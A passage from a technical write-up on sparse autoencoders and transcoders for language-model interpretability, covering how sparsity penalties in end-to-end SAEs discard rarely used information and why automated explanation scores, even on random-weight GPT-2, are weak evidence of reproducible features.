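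The sparsity penalty makes an end-to-end SAE likely to discard such information. The plain end-to-end SAE that Braun and colleagues trained at layer 6 had a penalty of $3/768\approx0.0039$ per unit of activation. A feature with an activation of 10 therefore adds 0.039 to the loss at every token where it is active, and it must reduce the KL divergence by at least that much on average to be worth keeping at that strength. Suppose the information affects the prediction at only one in 1,000 of these tokens, where omitting it would cause a KL divergence of 1. The average benefit is then 0.001, almost 40 times too small. Their local SAE at the same layer would keep the feature, because its penalty would be only 0.052, while omitting it would add a squared error of $10^2=100$ if no other feature covers its direction.

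The one-in-1,000 case could be the one that matters in an audit. The same information could also become important after the model is trained further, and a dictionary trained before then would not contain it.

In the experiments of Braun and colleagues, the SAE with later-layer reconstruction mostly ignored the direction before layer 10 that barely affects predictions. This direction distinguishes the first token of a text, and to a lesser extent the markers between documents, from everything else. Losing this information is probably harmless, and ignoring the direction gave a cleaner dictionary, but the dictionary is no longer a reliable record of what the activations contain.

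Positional information may be another case. In one region of Braun and colleagues' map of layer 6, where many features activate only late in a text, the local SAE had 91 features and the end-to-end SAE had 18. They did not rule out that the end-to-end SAE has positional features elsewhere on the map.

Transcoders omit information for a different reason: they are trained to predict the output of one MLP, so training doesn't push them to represent anything in the input that this MLP ignores, even if later layers use it. Transcoders at those layers might capture it, but information that only passes through the residual stream, or that only attention uses, could be missing from all of them. An SAE trained on reconstruction is therefore better for auditing what a model represents, as opposed to how it produces its answers. So is an SAE whose loss at least includes the reconstruction error at its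 own layer, as Karvonen's does.

### High scores without reproducible features

The earlier example of "animal" and "dog" shows why a good explanation of a feature is weak evidence that a decomposition is correct. A language model could describe the separate and merged features equally accurately, so both dictionaries could get perfect scores. Each score compares a feature only with its own explanation, not with the features another dictionary might have used.

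The problem also appeared in the control experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues on a GPT-2 with random weights, where features could score highly even though few reappeared in other runs. The share of stable features in this network collapsed across a wide range of similarity thresholds, while a large share remained stable in the trained network. The scores came from a detection test in which one language model, Qwen3-32B, both wrote the explanations and judged held-out texts.

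A random network can score highly because it still gives each token its own vector. A feature can therefore respond to a particular word or word fragment, and an explanation that names it will be accurate. That explanation describes the text rather than anything the network has learned to compute. As Gerasimov and colleagues note, Heap and colleagues had already found in 2025 that SAEs on random transformers can have plausible explanations.

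Scores do give some information about reproducibility within a trained model. In the GPT-2 SAEs, stable features were about 4.5 times as likely as unstable ones to have a perfect detection score. Their explanations also differed. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of explanations for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% for unstable features and 32.0% for stable ones. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from the explanations alone with 88% accuracy on a balanced set of 100.

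These differences nearly disappear when averaged over a whole dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, kept those most likely to reappear, and briefly trained a new SAE from them. The new SAE was much more stable than an ordinary one but had similar benchmark scores.

| Benchmark | Ordinary SAE | SAE built from stable features |
|---|---|---|
| Automated explanation (detection) | 0.818 | 0.850 |
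| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.107 | 0.090 |

Two of the four scores rose slightly and two fell, so a researcher could not tell from them alone which dictionary would be stable across retraining. Gerasimov and colleagues ran the random-network control only on SAEs trained for reconstruction. Repeating it with transcoders would show whether the transcoders' higher scores depend on anything the MLP has learned.
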